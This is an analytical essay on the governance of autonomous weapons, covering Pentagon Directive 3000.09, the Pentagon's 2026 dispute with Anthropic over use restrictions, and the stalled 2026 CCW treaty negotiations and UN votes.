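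This is a good argument for drones that can navigate and attack a chosen target without a communications link, but a weaker one for letting them select people to attack. The campaigners' proposed treaty would allow a good deal of autonomy against ships and missiles.

There is also little evidence so far that Replicator deterred anyone. Hicks and Sherman were pleased when Chinese state television ran a segment on it within days that included a hologram of Hicks, but Chinese commentators called the programme "a fantasy". One would equally expect attention from Beijing if the arms race that the 14 groups warned about were starting.

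On human control, the Pentagon points to Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in January 2023. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says the directive requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and whoever uses it must follow the law of war.

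The Defense Department's policy does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often think it does. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon has to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

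Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive made clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. It also noted that the new text replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds more like a prediction than an order. A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide. The vagueness of "appropriate" matters more, because reviewers could apply it differently in different settings. A commander who picks a district and a two-hour window, then launches a drone that finds its own targets there, has exercised some judgment. A reviewer could call that enough for a submarine hunt but too little for a town. The campaigners want a treaty to set the required level of judgment in advance, rather than leave it to officials who also want the weapon, as the directive does.

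The companies make a blunter case. Luckey, of Replicator supplier Anduril, says that societies need "a warrior class" and people like him who lose no sleep over making "tools of violence in order to preserve freedom". Public Citizen quoted this as a hint of what Anduril might build, but his enthusiasm is not evidence of how the company's drones choose targets. Luckey makes a much better argument when he says there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't distinguish a school bus from a tank. Armies already use weapons that kill without any human decision at the time, and adding sensors that can make that distinction would improve them.

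Human Rights Watch can answer that governments banned antipersonnel mines because nobody controls whom they kill. But many mines remain legal, including those designed for vehicles, and Luckey's comparison holds for them. It doesn't support replacing a human pilot with a drone, because the drone's software has to do better than a person.

By contrast, Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which makes drones and the software that flies them, said in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted that. If he is right, a law against such weapons would have little effect on his company. His colleague Brett Darcey has been more cautious than the Pentagon about timing. He told reporters in 2023 that it was "dangerous" to design the software for the Air Force's planned combat drones before the aircraft existed, and that trustworthy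 versions were years away.

### Who created the demand

Most of the evidence suggests that the state created the market for autonomous weapons in Replicator's case, rather than companies like Anduril and their investors, although such companies profit from these weapons and argue for them in public. The idea came from Hicks's office, and one venture capitalist in defence technology compared the surprise announcement to "a really, really strong sucker punch". Hicks and Sherman thought American industry was too immature to supply cheap drones in quantity. They hoped government orders would build up the sector, which Chinese competition had largely crowded out.

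In December 2023, several executives complained anonymously to Politico that Replicator was confusing. Christian Brose, then president of Anduril, told them to "lend a hand" and stop talking. He wrote that Hicks was trying to do what many in defence technology had been urging. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted to name more of the chosen suppliers publicly because private investors were waiting for proof that the Pentagon would buy.

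Hicks and Sherman are also not neutral on this point. Former officials would rather be seen as having invented a policy than as having given in to lobbying, and Hicks now sits on a company board and advises others in the private sector. Their history describes events inside the Pentagon, so it cannot establish what companies were telling Congress.

Customer and supplier have since become harder to separate. Luckey now helps to direct a Pentagon study of future war, and Owen West, who leads the project to create the new command, used to trade energy at Goldman Sachs. It is fair to call many of these weapons "commercially developed", but "commercially driven" goes too far, because the state decided to buy them and paid for them. Since the state makes that decision, a company's refusal only works if the state can't find another supplier.

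### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a defence contract but would not let the military use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use". On 27 February 2026 it rejected Anthropic's conditions, and Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted those terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

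Human Rights Watch took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. It urged the governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen the draft treaty. Its concern about the contract wording is well founded. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a clause allowing "any lawful use" permits them wherever the general law of war does.

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, praised Anthropic but said in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He asked lawmakers to turn the red lines into law, called current AI systems unpredictable and brittle, and repeated the institute's warning about proliferation. He also commended OpenAI for defending the same principle, which is hard to reconcile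 with Human Rights Watch's account of OpenAI's deal.

The government's position is stronger than the treatment of Anthropic suggests. Soldiers need to know that their equipment will work, and voters did not elect a software company to decide how the army fights. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system a mission depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, apart from temporary exceptions. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* pointed out that a supplier with safety concerns after delivery can no longer withdraw its model on its own.

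Tegmark and the White House agree that companies should not make the final decision. Tegmark would leave it to legislators, whereas the memorandum leaves it to the president and the military. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Did the January memo remove the human?

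Human Rights Watch made a more serious charge during the dispute, writing that the Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The memo's text doesn't support this. Hegseth mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment in it (Department of War, 2026), but the directive is a separate policy, and omitting it does not cancel it. The memo does have a classified annex, which could contain more on this.

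Human Rights Watch would have had a stronger case if it had argued that the memo made the requirement easier to set aside. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which prioritizes speed. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

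In a June memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told officials to review it every year, which suggests that it remained in force. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. So the 2023 wording on human judgment apparently still applies, but nobody outside the government knows whether the next version will keep it.

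The present rules also need people to apply them. In 2022, the Pentagon put one office in charge of overseeing its responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the month of the Anthropic dispute, the office had filled three of its ten posts, according to congressional auditors cited in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

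## The push for a treaty and the states that resist it

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and Google dropped its pledge unilaterally. The campaigners therefore want rules that no single official or company can change. They are asking governments for a new treaty, or a protocol to an existing one, that would legally bind the states that join.

### What the treaty would contain

The campaigners favour a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They would ban systems that target people, however accurately, and systems that nobody can meaningfully control. Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, would remain legal within limits on their targets, area and period of operation. The ICRC proposes much the same, but would ban unpredictable systems rather than systems without meaningful human control.

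Many governments say they support two tiers but would put much less in the first. In 2022 a group of European states that included France and Germany proposed outlawing only lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few armies want such weapons, so the ban would restrict them little. A ban on targeting people would restrict them more, because it would rule out drones that find and attack infantry on their own. Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, that the draft under discussion in Geneva did not deal with such weapons.

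A treaty would bind companies only through national law. The 1997 landmine treaty, for example, requires each member to penalize anyone who makes the weapon on its territory. Under a similar clause, a German drone maker could be prosecuted for building a banned system if Germany had joined. An American company could keep building such systems if the United States stayed out, though it might lose customers and suppliers in member states. This would seriously limit the treaty's effect, because most of the manufacturers in this dispute are based in countries that resist binding rules. Anduril and Shield AI are American, STM is Turkish, the Harpy is made in Israel, and the Lancet is made in Russia.

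### Where states could negotiate it

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its members add a protocol for each type of weapon, and each binds only the states that accept it. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). But members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal.

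The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no state has a veto. Its resolutions cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon, but it can convene a conference to write a treaty, or adopt a treaty itself and open it for signature. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

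Governments can also leave the UN's forums, as they did for the two treaties that the campaigners most often cite. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. Canada then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines, and 122 did so that December. In November 2006 CCW members failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions. Norway gathered the willing states in Oslo three months later, and they adopted a treaty in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

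The campaigners can have a treaty negotiated with the major military powers, or one that those powers cannot block, but they have had little success so far in getting both.

### The votes in New York

The General Assembly votes twice on disarmament resolutions. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. Attendance varies, so the two tallies are not directly comparable.

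In December 2023 the full Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Resolution 79/62 passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where states outside the CCW could take part.

In the First Committee, 156 states supported the 2025 draft, and 163 voted for the 2026 draft on 29 October 2026. The 2026 draft called on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, five states (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) voted against it and nine, including China, abstained.

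A state can vote for one of these resolutions without committing to join a treaty. The United States voted for both the 2023 and 2024 resolutions although it already opposed a binding instrument. Those resolutions called for reports and meetings, which a government can easily support. The 2026 vote is better evidence of support for a treaty because the draft called for negotiations, but the draft did not specify what states would negotiate.

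### From "possible measures" to "an instrument"

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017 and also works by consensus. In 2021 the group could not agree on a report for that December's review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The conference told the group to continue and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (mandate quoted in UN, 2022).

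In 2023 CCW members gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. The experts said armies should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, area and duration, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They also asked for precautions against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too easily, and agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a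 machine.

These points resemble the second tier of the campaigners' treaty, but the first tier is missing. The ICRC complained that the experts had agreed on no prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. The final text omitted a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, despite wide support for it. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the two governments. He publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he is unlikely to be neutral, but the ICRC's account of the missing bans is consistent with his criticism.

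### The November 2026 conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early morning of 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, but they had not yet begun to negotiate one. Just before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

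Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. A second proposal allowed two years, and according to Løvold, a clear majority supported it early in the week. The United States wanted five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. 日本時事新聞 took the details of the proposals from the conference papers.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
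|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft ready for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | A new protocol | Draft ready for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

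NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The objection was part of a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates continued informally.

Løvold gives the most detailed account of the last night of talks, which took place behind closed doors. Supporters of a treaty kept offering weaker wording to try to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and within 90 minutes "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions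 was gone. Delegates announced the deal at 4:30.

Russia was the most obstructive government that week, but others also benefited from its veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The final document does not name the states that objected, so evidence of who blocked what comes from journalists and participants.

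Under the new mandate, the experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. They will consider how existing humanitarian law applies, what would help states to follow it, and whether that law needs developing. They must also recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Their next session starts on 1 March 2027.

The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", so repeating the word commits governments to nothing new. Governments have made some progress on what they ask the experts to produce, moving from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to the instrument itself. That progress matters only if governments agree to make the instrument binding, and Russia or the United States can still refuse in 2028.

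Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule. His colleague Anna Hehir told NPR that the weapons would probably spread in the meantime to criminals and other private groups.

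### Counting the supporters

In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a legally binding instrument. Halfway through the Review Conference, it published a lower figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 130 is a running total of positions taken over the years by states inside and outside the CCW, whereas the 98 refers to support at one conference, so the difference does not mean that 32 governments had changed their minds.

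Both figures are reasonable measures of support for a treaty in principle, but poor measures of agreement on its contents. A government that wants to ban all weapons that target people counts as a supporter, and so does one that would ban only weapons outside any human control. The coalition also gives a smaller, more useful figure of more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

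The 66 states matter because Article 8 of the CCW allows a state to propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks every member for its view and must convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. A majority of the 128 members is 65, so the 66 would be enough if they all agreed. Stop Killer Robots recommended using this procedure if the November conference failed.

The 66 states that called the draft a good basis for negotiations might not all vote to start them over the objections of the United States and Russia. Such a vote is harder than endorsing a draft, and some of the 66 depend on the United States for their defence. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the Convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that they can still veto a protocol at the end of the conference, even if they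 could not prevent the conference from starting.

A separate treaty on the Ottawa or Oslo model avoids that problem, and Løvold concluded after the conference that serious states would have to look beyond the CCW. But those earlier treaties had states to lead them, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. The obvious candidates this time are the seven states behind the one-year proposal. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of binding rules had softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, which suggests that some of them still value the CCW more than the campaigners do.

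### The opponents' case

In a paper submitted on 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. The American claim that no need has been shown is weakest for weapons that target people, because existing law does not settle whether a machine may select human targets.

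Some governments say that it is too early to define the weapons and that a treaty could fix a definition that soon goes out of date. This argument was more convincing before September 2026, when the experts agreed on a description by consensus. Some cases are still hard to classify. If a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, and the drone loses it and picks another, a human chose only the first target. Negotiators would have to settle such cases, but they could do so while writing a treaty, as the seven states proposed.

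The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of the states with advanced technology. Russia and North Korea voted against the October draft and China abstained, and 日本時事新聞 pointed out that a protocol without them would bind Japan but not these neighbours. Members could also cheat, because an inspector may be unable to tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one.

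Under the two-tier approach, a treaty member could still use regulated autonomous weapons against incoming missiles, drones and ships, so it would not be defenceless against a rival that stayed out. But it would have to give up autonomous weapons that attack soldiers, and a country that expects a larger army to invade may be unwilling to do that.

The United States promotes voluntary rules as an alternative to a treaty, because governments can apply them without waiting for ratification and revise them as the technology changes. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states agree to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration attracted support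 quickly, partly because it bans nothing and has no penalties. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it binds these rivals of the United States no more than a treaty would.

Speed is also a poor argument for the guidelines Washington proposed in Geneva. Under its timetable, a first version would have been ready by the end of 2029, whereas states signed the landmine ban 14 months after Canada invited them to do so.

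### Would a treaty restrain states that stay out?

Campaigners answer the objection about rivals by arguing that a ban stigmatises a weapon, making even governments outside the treaty hesitate to use it and companies hesitate to make it. Some evidence supports this. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but used almost no antipersonnel mines in the decades after 1997. It had not joined the cluster munitions treaty either when Textron, the last American manufacturer of those weapons, stopped making them in 2016, blaming the difficulty of getting political approval for exports.

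The stigma against landmines and cluster munitions seems to have worked best on governments that did not badly need them, and war in Europe has weakened it. Russia has laid antipersonnel mines across Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines for it in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. That same year, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

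Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines, because armies that fight with drones would gain a great deal from needing fewer pilots. Stigma also depends on people knowing that someone has used the weapon. Doctors can usually recognise a landmine injury, and cluster bombs leave unexploded pieces on the ground. A drone that picked its own target may leave the same wreckage as a piloted one, as the argument over the Kargu in Libya showed. The army that launched the drone can also say that a person chose the target.
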